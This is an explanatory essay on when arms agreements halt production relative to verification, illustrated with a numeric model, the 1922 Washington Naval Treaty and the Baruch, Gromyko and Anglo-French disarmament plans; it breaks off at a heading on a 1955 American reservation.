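# Halting weapons production before or after verification: the order of steps in arms control, and in proposals to pause AI training

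## Why the order of halting, checking and reducing matters

In a well-known 1961 definition, quoted in *Nuclear Arms Control* (Miller, 2021), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described arms control as every form of military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, or less expensive to prepare for. An arms control agreement can include a halt, a reduction and verification. In a halt, the parties stop making, building or testing something, whatever happens to the weapons they already have. In a reduction, they destroy, convert or surrender existing weapons. Verification is how each party finds out whether the others are keeping their obligations.

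Halting, checking and reducing need not start on the same day, so the parties have to decide whether factories close before or after inspectors arrive. According to *The politics of verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the first important disarmament dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union was about how control should relate to the ban on weapons, rather than how much inspection to have. The Americans considered a promise to disarm an empty gesture without assurance of control, while the Soviets thought inspection of military activities without disarmament amounted to espionage.

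### The dates in an agreement

Signing a treaty usually does not bind a state to its full terms. The treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, after each state has approved it at home. In the United States, approval requires a two-thirds majority of the Senate. The United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, on April 8, 2010, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011 (Woolf 2011, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*). Its predecessor, START, was signed in 1991 and entered into force in 1994. START II, which the two governments signed in 1993, never entered into force. A halt that waits for entry into force may therefore wait a long time. This is one reason states sometimes halt at signature or declare a moratorium, a halt that a state announces on its own authority and can end at will.

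The baseline declaration comes next. In it, a party lists what it holds and where, and the first inspection tests that list. Reductions may not end until many years later. Negotiators can place each of these dates almost anywhere. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 set only an end date, December 31, 2012, when each side was to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. Woolf points out that before that day neither party had anything to comply with or violate. The parties to START, by contrast, made a separate agreement to show each other their weapons before the treaty was in force, so that inspectors would know what they were looking for. *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (Pomper, Moon and colleagues, 2024), a design for tracking individual warheads, suggests starting the baseline work at signature, because entry into force "could take a long time".

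The most important gap here is the unverified interval, which runs from the day a halt begins to the day the other side can check it.

### How one side checks the other

States can do some checking without inspectors. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and electronic listening systems, which work from outside the other's territory. States run them for ordinary intelligence whether or not they have a treaty, so they are already working when a halt begins, and each side can usually see some of what the other is doing before formal verification starts. Treaties can make these systems more effective. In the agreements of the 1970s, Woolf notes, each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's systems or to conceal forces from them. But satellites work best on large objects, and Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*,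 expect them to do worse with warheads than they did with missiles and bombers.

Researchers have been trying to extend what a state can learn from a distance. Glaser and Niemeyer (2021) list the methods that experts consider most promising when there is no access to a site: satellite imagery, environmental sampling over wide areas, detectors that work from a distance, and surveillance of the site's perimeter. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes checking limits on nuclear forces by remote sensing alone, with some cooperation from the observed state. The proposal was a response to Russia's suspension of its part in New START and its opposition to intrusive inspections. Such a scheme would also shorten the time that a halt goes unverified, because it would not have to wait for inspectors.

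Most modern treaties begin with declarations, which inspectors then check by sampling. They make baseline visits to confirm the initial list, short-notice visits to declared sites, and sometimes "suspect-site" visits to places where no weapons should be. The most direct way to verify a halt in production is to station inspectors outside an assembly plant to check the number and type of items that leave it. This works well for declared plants but gives no information about undeclared ones, for which a state has to rely on its own intelligence or on suspect-site visits.

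Setting all this up takes time. Pomper and colleagues counted 55 Russian and 15 American sites in their model of the two warhead systems, and they treat those as lower figures. A four-person team would need 10 to 24 hours at each site, and at least six teams would have to work through the list while neither side moved a warhead. Before inspections began, the two governments would have to agree on sensors, maps, equipment and procedures. Pomper and colleagues warn that no estimate of the time needed for those preparations would be reliable, but they think one to two years is a reasonable minimum, and perhaps three.

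### Three orders

In a halt-first order, the parties stop production before the means of verifying the halt are in place. In a verification-first order, they stop production only once those means are working. In a phased order, they link halts, inspections and reductions in a series of steps, and completing each step allows the next to begin.

The classic text for the phased order is the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (1961), which the United States and the Soviet Union sent to the United Nations that September. States would disarm in an agreed sequence of stages, each with a time limit. They would enter a new stage only after a review had found that every measure of the previous stage had been "implemented and verified" and that any extra verification needed for the new one was, "when appropriate, ready to operate". No state was to gain a military advantage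 at any stage, and the whole process was to be under strict international control.

The agreement on stages left a major disagreement about what inspectors could check. According to SIPRI, the American negotiator John McCloy at once told his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, that inspectors must be able to confirm what each side kept as well as what it gave up. Zorin replied that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed" to control over armaments. This distinction matters because an inspector who watches a state destroy 100 weapons out of a supposed 1,000 still does not know whether 900 are left or 1,100.

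A phased order also lets any party stop the whole process by disputing whether the previous step is complete. Still, when Mayhew and colleagues ran a workshop for diplomats and military experts, most participants leaned towards starting with simple accounting and building from there, because they thought an achievable narrow agreement was worth more than a comprehensive one out of reach.

### An invented example

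In this invented example, two states each hold 1,000 weapons and build 100 a year. They sign an agreement to halt production and later reduce their stockpiles, and inspections take two years to set up. A cheat is a state that secretly keeps building 100 a year, whatever it has promised. The table shows the position on the day the inspectors start work.

| Order | Both states honest | One state cheats | Cheat's lead |
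|---|---|---|---|
| Halt-first: production stops at signature | 1,000 each | 1,200 against 1,000 | 200 |
| Verification-first: production stops after two years | 1,200 each | 1,200 against 1,200 | 0 |
| Phased: production halves at signature, then stops after two years | 1,100 each | 1,200 against 1,100 | 100 |

In general, let $r$ be the yearly rate of production, $T$ the unverified interval in years, and $h$ the share of production that the parties halt at signature. Then the cheat's lead is $hrT$, and each honest state builds $(1-h)rT$ extra weapons. The two always add up to $rT$, here 200, so raising $h$ increases the cheat's lead by as much as it reduces the extra weapons. Shortening $T$ reduces both. If inspectors could start after six months, the total would be 50.

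The figure of 200 is close to a worst case for secret building at the old rate. Woolf notes that a state that wants to hide a violation may have to build new facilities or alter old ones, which adds to the cost and can lower its own confidence in the weapons. It also has to avoid detection by the other side's satellites. But in this example a cheating state could build faster than before. Two honest states under the verification-first order could also rush to build as much as they can while building is still legal, and both would then pass 1,200.

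A halt is easier to verify if both states make a baseline declaration of their weapons when they sign. Suppose they declare only when inspectors arrive, and one state, which had 1,000 weapons at signature, has since built 200 more. Its government can claim that it had 1,200 all along, and this can be hard to disprove because inspectors can count weapons more easily than date them. If both states had declared at signature, that government would have had to list 1,000 and later hide 200, or claim 1,200 at the outset and risk contradiction by the other side's intelligence. A declaration at signature takes little effort and doesn't require inspectors in the country, so even a halt-first agreement can include one.

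### When the cheat's gain would matter

Whether a lead of 200 is tolerable depends on what the cheat could do with it. No treaty is fully verifiable, and American officials have long used a more modest standard. In the 1970s they considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset it. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which would also detect violations that mattered only politically, though Woolf finds that the two standards were much alike in Senate testimony. Secretary of State James Baker defended START in those terms, saying in testimony that the Stimson Center (2010) quotes that the United States would detect any significant move beyond the limits well before it became a threat.

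What counts as "significant" depends on the size of the arsenals. Mayhew and colleagues observe that failing to detect a tenth of 4,000 warheads has far smaller consequences than failing to detect a tenth of 100, and that one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences if all others had been eliminated. In the example, the secret factory gives the cheating state 1,200 weapons against 1,000, a lead of only a fifth. If each state had started with 50 weapons and the factory had built at the same rate, the cheating state would have 250 against 50, a lead that could decide a war.

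The honest state's ability to respond to cheating also matters a great deal. Pugwash (1998), a movement of scientists working on disarmament, suggests that a fairly low standard of verification might be enough if states were able and willing to punish violators, or if any advantage from cheating would be short-lived. The danger is breakout, a secret or sudden return to the forbidden activity that is fast enough to gain an advantage before others respond. Detection is less useful to a state that has dismantled its production lines, because it cannot start matching a violation soon after discovering it, as a state with working lines can. Many American critics of the treaties of the 1970s and 1980s worried less that the US government would miss a violation than that it would see one and do nothing.

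Large arsenals make it safer to halt production before verifying, but it is also best to start verifying while arsenals are large. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that when stocks fall into the hundreds, states will trust a declaration more if inspectors have tested it for years on tens of thousands of warheads than if testing began after most of the warheads were gone. On this view, the parties should start verification while errors are still harmless. This argument gives them no reason to keep building weapons in the meantime.

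### Arguments for halting first

Halting first keeps the arsenals from growing. If verification comes first, the two states in the example pay to build 400 more weapons between them, then pay again to destroy them. *Freeze verification*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues on strategic grounds that some cheating is less risky than a continued build-up, because secret building adds little when both sides can already destroy each other. That argument is persuasive for superpowers with thousands of warheads but would be a poor guide for two states with twenty each.

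Halting early also keeps new types of weapon from being finished during the talks, and some of these are harder to check than the ones they replace. *The Verification Issue*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says that mobile missiles, smaller designs and cruise missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads have made checking more difficult, and it argues for tougher inspection terms as a result. The difficulty is at least as good a reason to stop such weapons at the design stage, since more of them enter service with each year of bargaining over inspection.

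A production halt also gives inspectors a simpler rule. If nothing may leave the factory, one new missile at the gate is a violation, whereas under a limit of 1,000 per side, inspectors need to know the side's total before they can tell whether a new missile is allowed. Mayhew and colleagues make a related point about reductions: complete elimination may be easier to verify than a limit, because states have less need for secrecy around weapons they are giving up altogether. A halt is harder to check if the parties may still replace worn-out weapons, because inspectors then have to match each new weapon to an old one.

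### Arguments for verifying first

A halt without checks gives an advantage to any state that breaks it, and one state may be more tempted to do so than the other. Heritage argues that Moscow could learn a great deal about American compliance from the press, public debate and congressional hearings, while Washington had no comparable sources on the Soviet Union. If only one of the two states in the example could keep a factory secret, the other would bear the risk of an unverified halt, so the more open state has good reason to want that period to be short. The strength of this argument depends on how much national technical means can detect, which varies by weapon.

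A state can also use its production as a bargaining chip. Once it has closed its production lines, the other side has what it wanted and less reason to admit inspectors. The Soviets answered that endless talk about inspection lets the real prize escape. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet ambassador at the nuclear test ban talks of the late 1950s, compared it to a quarrel over which moth-balls would best preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive in the woods. SIPRI gives him some credit, since two parties who already have the skin share an interest in preserving it, but also gives the American reply that it is wasteful to shoot the bear before anyone knows whether the skin will keep. SIPRI also warns that governments that did not want an agreement could demand inspections they knew the other side would refuse, or propose grand but empty principles, and that an outsider often cannot tell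 such a demand from a sincere one.

Finally, an immediate halt freezes the existing balance of weapons. The Soviet Union turned down an American proposal for a partial freeze in 1964 because, as the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control* recounts, it would have locked the country into strategic inferiority. In 1972, the SALT I agreement froze the United States at the lower number, with 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 1,618, and Miller notes that this raised serious concern in Congress. Delaying the halt may not correct an imbalance, however. If one state has 1,000 weapons and the other 600, and both go on building 100 a year while they wait for inspectors, the gap after two years is still 400. Both states can see that waiting helps the weaker one only if it builds faster than the stronger one.

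## How the Washington Naval Treaty stopped battleship construction without inspection

In 1921 the United States proposed freezing the balance between the world's largest navies, even though it was building more battleships than any other country and so had the most to give up. The United States was competing with Britain and Japan to build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers by which navies measured their strength. Historians at the U.S. Navy write that President Warren Harding saw a chance to gain politically by championing arms limitation, and that the British, French and Italian governments also faced voters who disliked high military spending. Harding invited those three governments and Japan to a conference in Washington.

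Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Conference on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan. In his speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that the powers could not regulate a naval race while it continued, because each building programme led to another. "There is only one adequate way out," he said, "and that is to end it now." He proposed that they abandon all their capital-ship programmes, build no new capital ships for at least ten years (the "naval holiday") and scrap a long list of ships. The Associated Press, in The Tampa Times, reported the total as 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons. The tonnage includes four planned British battlecruisers that the count of 66 appears to leave out.

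The argument over what should come first concerned politics rather than inspection. Some people wanted to settle the disputes in the Pacific and the Far East before discussing ships, and others wanted to discuss ships first. Hughes proposed negotiating both at once. Harding later told the Senate, in his *Address to the Senate Laying Before it a Group of Treaties* (1922), that his government had been unwilling to agree to naval reductions until it had new guarantees of peace.

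### How the powers counted unfinished ships

Hughes based his plan on "existing strength", which included the work already done on unfinished ships. A press report of 19 November in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, explained that a ship 50 percent complete counted as half a ship of its size. If a navy has $C$ tons of finished ships, and each unfinished ship $i$ will displace $t_i$ tons and is a fraction $p_i$ complete, its existing strength is

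$$S = C + \sum_i p_i t_i.$$

Hughes's advisers turned this into a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. According to the same press report, the ratio was generous to Japan, whose existing strength was closer to 50 than 60 percent of American or British strength.

The date of the halt mattered because each month of work raised $S$ by a different amount in each country. In the table, the first two columns come from Hughes's proposal. The third comes from the final treaty, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The last column is a rough sum of the fleet each power kept and the new ships it gave up, counting Japan's battleship *Mutsu* only once.

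| | New ships to abandon | Older ships to scrap | Fleet kept at first (tons) | Fleet with the new ships finished (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 (618,000 tons) | 15 (227,740 tons) | 500,650 | 1,118,650 |
| British Empire | 4 (172,000 tons) | 19 (411,375 tons) | 580,450 | 752,450 |
| Japan | 7 (289,100 tons) | 10 (159,828 tons) | 301,320 | 556,620 |

An immediate stop left Japan with 60 percent of the American tonnage and Britain with 116 percent. If all three countries had finished their new ships, Japan would have had 50 percent and Britain 67 percent. If even a short delay had let every unfinished ship advance by a tenth during the talks, existing American strength would have grown by 61,800 tons, Japanese strength by 28,910 and British strength by 17,200. Japan also planned eight ships that it had not yet laid down, which could have moved the ratio back in its favour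 some years later.

The United States was giving up a future lead on which it had already spent $332 million, according to the New Zealand delegate's official report, *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922). Some of the American ships were more than 80 percent complete. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* remarked that America wanted to "antedate" the construction holiday, since it was offering to scrap ships it had already begun.

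Japan's naval experts had hoped for a ratio of 10:10:7, but their government accepted 10:10:6. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, saw an advantage in the exchange because the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japan's interests in the Pacific, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The treaty also barred the United States, Britain and Japan from adding fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. A naval critic in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) dismissed the quarrel over the ratio as a "cloud of dust" that concealed Japan's real objective.

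### The dispute over the *Mutsu*

Hughes listed the *Mutsu* for scrapping as a ship that Japan had launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers replied that it was already in commission. Hughes's plan let each navy keep its newest finished ships but made it scrap every unfinished one, so Japan's right to keep a modern battleship of 33,800 tons depended on the last few weeks of work. The ship's status hardly affected the ratio, because a nearly finished ship counted as nearly a whole one.

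On 13 December Hughes, Katō and the British delegate Arthur Balfour reached a settlement. Japan had already accepted the ratio without conditions, according to another report in Papers Past, but Katō pleaded to keep the ship because feeling about it in Japan was intense. Balfour agreed on condition that the ratio stayed the same and Japan scrapped older tonnage to offset the addition. Japan gave up the older *Settsu*, which Hughes had put on the list of ships to keep.

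In an official statement printed in Papers Past's *Smaller Navies*, Hughes conceded that the difference in tonnage was small but said that the difference in efficiency was considerable. Japan would now have two ships designed after the naval Battle of Jutland in 1916. To restore the balance, the United States would finish two battleships that were about 90 percent complete and scrap the older *North Dakota* and *Delaware*. Britain had been ready to accept Hughes's original plan, but now wanted modern ships too. In May 1922, Austen Chamberlain told the House of Commons that the government had "no alternative" but to build two if it was to maintain the ratio (Hansard, 1922).

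The dispute added five battleships to Hughes's plan, according to the Navy General Board, a naval history site. Three were already under construction when the conference met, but Britain began its two afterwards, as a result of an exception meant to save one almost finished ship. In return for the five new ships, the three powers scrapped seven older ones. Britain exchanged four old ships for two new ones, which reduced its total tonnage by 21,500, although the new ships were among the most powerful in the world.

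### The halt began before the treaty was binding

The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. Two days later, work stopped on the American battleship *Washington*, according to the naval history blog Warships Research (2017). The Senate did not give its consent until 29 March, and the treaty entered into force only on 17 August 1923, as UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* records. The United States therefore stopped building the ship 18 months before the treaty obliged the country to scrap it.

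The delay came from a rule that all five powers had to deposit their ratifications before the treaty bound any of them. The British documents had reached Washington by August 1922. In *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State*, Phillips (1922) described telling a British diplomat that the embassy should hold them until the joint deposit, which was almost a year away. The conference had expected some delay, and its record (U.S. Naval War College, 1921) includes a separate resolution on the sale of ships before ratification.

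The treaty also removed any reason to start new ships during the talks. Hughes had wanted the ten-year holiday on laying down capital ships to run from signature, but the final text counted it from 12 November 1921, the day of his speech, with a few named exceptions. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all capital ships, "built or building", that the treaty did not allow them to keep, so if one of them had laid down another battleship in December 1921, it would have had to scrap it.

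Reductions followed on a fixed schedule. Within six months of entry into force, by February 1924, each power had to make its surplus ships incapable of fighting by removing or destroying the guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments and radio equipment, and either the conning tower and side armour or the main engines. Within 18 months, by February 1925, it had to sink the ships, break them up or, in a few cases, convert them to other uses. The United States used the unfinished *Washington* as a gunnery target and sank it in November 1924, about three months early. France and Italy scrapped nothing at first because their fleets were already small enough.

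### What the powers could see for themselves

The treaty contains no article on inspection and no penalty for cheating. Harding told the Senate that it provided for no "compulsive measures" against anyone and that its observance was "a matter of national honor". But the powers also had other reasons to expect each other to comply.

A battleship took years to build, usually in a large shipyard with thousands of workers, and in countries with elected parliaments its cost appeared in public budgets. Naval attachés, the naval officers posted to foreign embassies, routinely reported on shipyards. Hughes's proposal is good evidence of how much the Americans already knew, because it named the Japanese ships under construction and two more that Japan had not laid down but had assembled material for. "The essential facts are sufficiently known," Hughes told the delegates. Even in the dispute over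 the *Mutsu*, both sides knew that the ship existed and roughly how large it was.

The treaty turned this knowledge into something like a baseline declaration. It listed the name and tonnage of all 70 capital ships that the five powers could keep, so any other battleship in service would be a violation unless the treaty expressly allowed it. A power replacing an old ship had to tell the others which ship it was replacing, the dates on which it authorised, laid down and completed the new one, and the new ship's displacement and main dimensions. The unverified interval for battleships was therefore short, even without inspections. A government could hardly have built a secret battleship before the others noticed, and they could have responded because their own shipyards were still open.

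The negotiators dropped two of Hughes's stricter terms from the final text. One would have barred the powers from making hull sections, engines or guns before they authorised a replacement ship. The other would have required them to report when they scrapped the old ship. The ban on making parts early would have been useful against breakout but difficult to check from outside, because parts stored in a warehouse are much harder to see than a hull on a slipway.

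Weight was also difficult to check. The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", their weight when ready for sea but without fuel or reserve feed water for the boilers. A foreign observer could estimate a ship's length and width, but its weight also depends on how deep it sits in the water. Suppose a cruiser is 600 feet long and 60 feet wide, and its outline at the waterline fills 70 percent of that rectangle. A ton of seawater takes up about 35 cubic feet, so each extra foot of depth adds

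$$\frac{600 \times 60 \times 0.7}{35} = 720 \text{ tons}.$$

A cruiser that sat two feet deeper than its government reported would be 1,440 tons heavier, and an observer on shore could easily attribute the difference to fuel. Japan's *Myōkō* class and Italy's *Zara* class, built under the treaty's 10,000-ton limit for cruisers, were both well over it. Such violations were small compared with hiding a battleship, but they let the cheating navy give each ship better armour, guns or engines.

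### Building moved to cruisers and other smaller ships

Hughes had also tried to limit smaller warships. His plan allowed the United States and Britain 450,000 tons each of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 270,000, with separate limits for submarines. According to Salmond, this failed because Britain asked the conference to ban submarines altogether and, when the others refused, would not accept a limit on the ships that hunted them. The British delegates said that in the First World War an average of only nine or ten German submarines at a time had operated near the British coast, but that Britain had needed at least 3,000 vessels to counter them. The treaty lacked these limits because the countries disagreed about what each navy needed, and better verification would not have resolved that disagreement.

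The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but let the powers build as many cruisers as they liked. Any larger warship that was not an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship, so a navy that wanted the strongest ship it could still freely build had good reason to build cruisers at the limit. Each power could also build two large aircraft carriers from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap.

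A 1922 trade journal, preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, reported that Japan was building 140 warships totalling more than 200,000 tons in classes whose total tonnage the treaty did not limit, while the United States was building 52 totalling 116,000 tons. The average sizes, about 1,400 tons for Japan and 2,200 for the United States, suggest that most of these ships were much smaller than the largest cruisers the treaty allowed. The totals also show that Japan was outbuilding the United States in these classes, despite the American five-to-three advantage in battleships. According to a later American delegation statement on ibiblio, the three largest navies did not extend the limits to all types of warship until the London conference of 1930.

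### Whether the halt saved money and reduced tension

The treaty saved the powers the cost of finishing and running the new ships, and of any further ships that rivals would have built in reply, less whatever the navies then spent on cruisers and carriers. A March 1922 account in Papers Past put the cost of the 66 ships at £554.4 million and their upkeep at £26.4 million a year. It is easy to exaggerate the saving from these figures, because the powers could not recover what they had already spent on the ships, and Britain had scrapped some of its older ones before the conference.

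Historians differ over how much the treaty achieved. *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* (Andrade, 1966) concludes that the naval treaties generally made the United States more secure. It also finds that American naval strategists adapted to the limits far more easily than to neglect by Congress, which suggests that some of the saving might have come without a treaty. *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (Hall, 1982) gives more weight to the rivalry between Britain and the United States, which continued as governments tried to extend the limits. The two views are compatible if the halt ended the battleship race but left the powers to compete in ships it did not cover. Salmond had already warned in 1922 that the treaty restricted battleships but not the aircraft that might one day sink them.

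Whether the treaty reduced tension is harder to judge. Andrade finds that disarmament conferences were less likely to succeed when the antagonism between states was more fundamental, so the calm of the 1920s may have been as much a cause of the treaty's success as a result of it. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936, so the other powers had two years' warning that a secret breakout would not have given them. Delegates signed a replacement in London in March 1936, but Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, told the Senate that it did not reduce total tonnage and that Japan and Italy had not signed.

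## Control before prohibition in the plans for atomic disarmament, 1946 to 1957

The naval powers of 1922 did not need inspectors to stop building battleships, because each could see the others' shipyards. In 1946 governments could not see each other's atomic work, and a bomb was small enough to hide in a shed. That January the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. The Commission was to work in stages, with the success of each creating the confidence needed for the next. The American and Soviet delegates soon disagreed about what should come first.

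### The Baruch and Gromyko plans

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority to own or manage all atomic activities dangerous to world security and to license and inspect the others. The nations would first agree on a system of control, put it "into effective operation" and fix punishments for violators. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full technical knowledge. Baruch gave no dates for these steps.

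Baruch said only that control would come into effect in successive stages. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American study his plan built on, was more specific. In the text published by the Nuclear Museum, control would begin with raw materials, then extend to industrial production and finally to explosives. The United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the new agency opened.

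Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention, reprinted in a Soviet collection in the Marxists Internet Archive. The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, would ban their production and storage, and would destroy all finished and unfinished weapons within three months of entry into force. Within six months, each state would pass laws to punish violators. The draft did not provide for inspectors. A second proposal dealt with control, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report in the National Library of New Zealand.

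The table shows what each country would have held after the first steps of each plan but before the control system was complete.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch: control first | Bombs, and factories still making more | No bombs; uranium deposits open to an international survey |
| Gromyko: prohibition first | No bombs, but the factories and knowledge to make them again | No bombs; atomic research free from inspection |

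The Soviets thought the American order of steps was a trap because the United States could keep building bombs while the Authority surveyed Soviet uranium and took over Soviet plants. If the scheme had then collapsed, the Americans would have had a larger stockpile and detailed knowledge of the Soviet atomic industry. Baruch did not say who would decide when control was fully effective, so the Soviets had reason to fear that the Americans would never be satisfied. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records the complaint that his plan "postponed everything essential".

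The Americans and their allies thought the Soviet plan to put prohibition before control would leave any country that kept its promise at a disadvantage. *Soviet's Proposal*, a July 1946 report in Papers Past, describes how the Dutch delegate Eelco van Kleffens pointed to the 1925 protocol against gas and bacterial warfare. Thirty countries had signed it, but all the major states had continued their research and held great stocks during the war. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the protocol banned using such weapons but not possessing them.

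Timing is a stronger argument for the American position. Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, a little over three years after he spoke. If the United States had destroyed its bombs in 1946 and the talks about control had dragged on for three years, the Soviet Union could have had the world's only atomic weapon by the time the talks ended. Gromyko's draft did not require the Americans to close their reactors or enrichment plants, so they could have rebuilt their stockpile fairly quickly, but they would have needed to discover the Soviet programme in time.

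The two plans also differed on punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the great powers' Security Council veto for atomic violations. He warned that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which would leave little time for debate. Gromyko wanted the Security Council to handle violations under its usual rules, which would have let the Soviet Union veto any action against itself. According to *Atomic Energy Control* (Papers Past), he argued that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, since no inspection could guarantee peace without cooperation among nations.

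The commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union abstaining, according to a U.S. government chronology published by ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The vote had little practical effect because no such plan could work without the Soviet Union.

### What the Soviet Union offered on inspection

Over the next six years the Soviet Union came to accept more international control. In June 1947 its delegation proposed an International Control Commission whose staff could enter any enterprise that mined, produced or stored atomic materials, examine its records, and weigh and analyse the materials. They would visit periodically and make special inspections if they suspected a violation. The parties would still conclude the ban first and then negotiate the control convention in accordance with it. In 1948 the Soviet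 Union proposed that the ban and the controls begin simultaneously, and in 1952 it accepted permanent inspection in place of periodic visits.

The United States rejected all these offers, now objecting more to the kind of control than to its timing. Under Baruch's plan, only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so finding one run by anyone else would prove a violation. The Soviet plan let governments keep their plants, so inspectors would have to determine whether a government was secretly diverting material from a lawful plant into bombs. This is much harder, especially if inspectors visit only occasionally.

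The Soviets had another objection to the American system that a change of timetable could not resolve. They expected the United States to control the Authority through a friendly majority at the United Nations, and they believed that its staff would collect military intelligence. In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed to disclose and verify all armed forces and weapons, including atomic ones, in progressive steps. The Soviet Union rejected this within weeks and again asked for a convention prohibiting atomic weapons, according to the chronology published by ICAAD.

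### The Anglo-French memorandum of June 1954

By 1954 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and had tested a hydrogen bomb, so a ban would have required both sides to give up weapons. Western governments, however, relied on nuclear weapons to offset the large Soviet army and did not want to give them up before that army shrank. Britain and France therefore combined nuclear and conventional disarmament in a single timetable, which they presented on 11 June 1954 to a subcommittee of the United Nations Disarmament Commission whose other members were the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union.

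The steps were as follows:

1. The states set up a control organ and put its inspectors in position.
2. They freeze their military manpower and spending at the levels of 1953.
3. They carry out half of the agreed reductions in conventional forces and weapons.
4. When those reductions are complete, they stop making nuclear weapons.
5. They carry out the second half of the conventional reductions.
6. They prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons and all other weapons of mass destruction.

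The control organ would regulate the timing of the phases, according to the British government's summary in Hansard (1954). The plan was phased, but it put verification strictly first, since even the freeze would wait for the inspectors. No limit would apply without verification, at least for anything the inspectors could check. But both sides could keep making nuclear weapons through the first three steps, however long those took.

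The Soviet Union had the most to lose from this delay. Its advantage was in conventional forces, and it would have to make half of the agreed cuts in these forces while the American nuclear stockpile was still growing. Western governments worried that if they gave up nuclear weapons first, they would face the full Soviet army without the weapons they depended on to deter it.

At first the Soviet government refused to discuss the Anglo-French plan unless the others accepted an immediate and unconditional ban on nuclear weapons, as Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the Commons (Hansard, 1954). On 30 September it dropped this demand and agreed to negotiate on the basis of the plan. In the debate that followed, the Australian delegate Percy Spender said the two sides' aims were so similar that he regarded them as "practically in agreement", according to a United Nations record. But in February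 1955 the Soviet government returned to something like its old position. It proposed that states destroy all their nuclear stocks and hold their forces at the level of 1 January 1955, according to a statement printed in Papers Past.

### The Soviet proposals of 10 May 1955

On 19 April 1955 Britain and France offered to start eliminating nuclear weapons when three-quarters of the conventional reductions were complete, instead of all of them. The Soviet delegate criticised the offer for several weeks, but his government accepted it on 10 May.

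Anthony Nutting, the minister who had negotiated for Britain, listed the other concessions in Hansard (1955). The Soviet Union accepted the Western ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 each for Britain and France. It also accepted, for the first time, a single control organ that would operate throughout the programme and gain powers as the programme advanced.

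Under the 1954 plan, a state that had to cut its forces from 4 million men to 1.5 million would have to discharge all 2.5 million before nuclear elimination began. With the new threshold, elimination would begin after it had discharged 1,875,000, with 2,125,000 still under arms. The last quarter of the conventional cuts and the destruction of the nuclear weapons would then happen at the same time, so neither side would have to finish first.

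The Soviet text also changed the conditions for halting nuclear production. In both plans the halt followed the first half of the conventional cuts, but in the Anglo-French version it also depended on the control organ being ready. The Soviet version set dates instead. States would make the first half of the cuts in 1956, stop producing nuclear weapons at the start of the second stage in 1957, and finish the whole programme that year. They would stop testing nuclear weapons as one of the first measures. If the inspectors were late, the production halt would still begin on schedule but would go unverified until they were ready.

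Nutting thought it unclear whether the control organ proposed by the Soviet Union would have enough power to guarantee that every state complied. In the first stage, its inspectors would man posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for preparations for a surprise attack. They might well notice troop movements but would be unlikely to notice a few kilograms of plutonium.

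The Soviet government acknowledged that there were "possibilities beyond the reach of international control" for making nuclear weapons in secret, as quoted in a chronology published by ICAAD. The government also warned that an aggressor could build up a hidden stock for a surprise attack. Inspectors could watch a reactor from the day they arrived, but they could not be sure how much plutonium it had produced in earlier years, or where all of it had gone.

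This admission caused more trouble for the Anglo-French plan than for the Soviet one. If nobody could find hidden weapons, an honest control organ could never report that it was ready to enforce their elimination, so the last step of the plan would never begin. A halt in production was easier to verify, because the plants that made the material were large and had to keep running.

### The American reservation of September 1955

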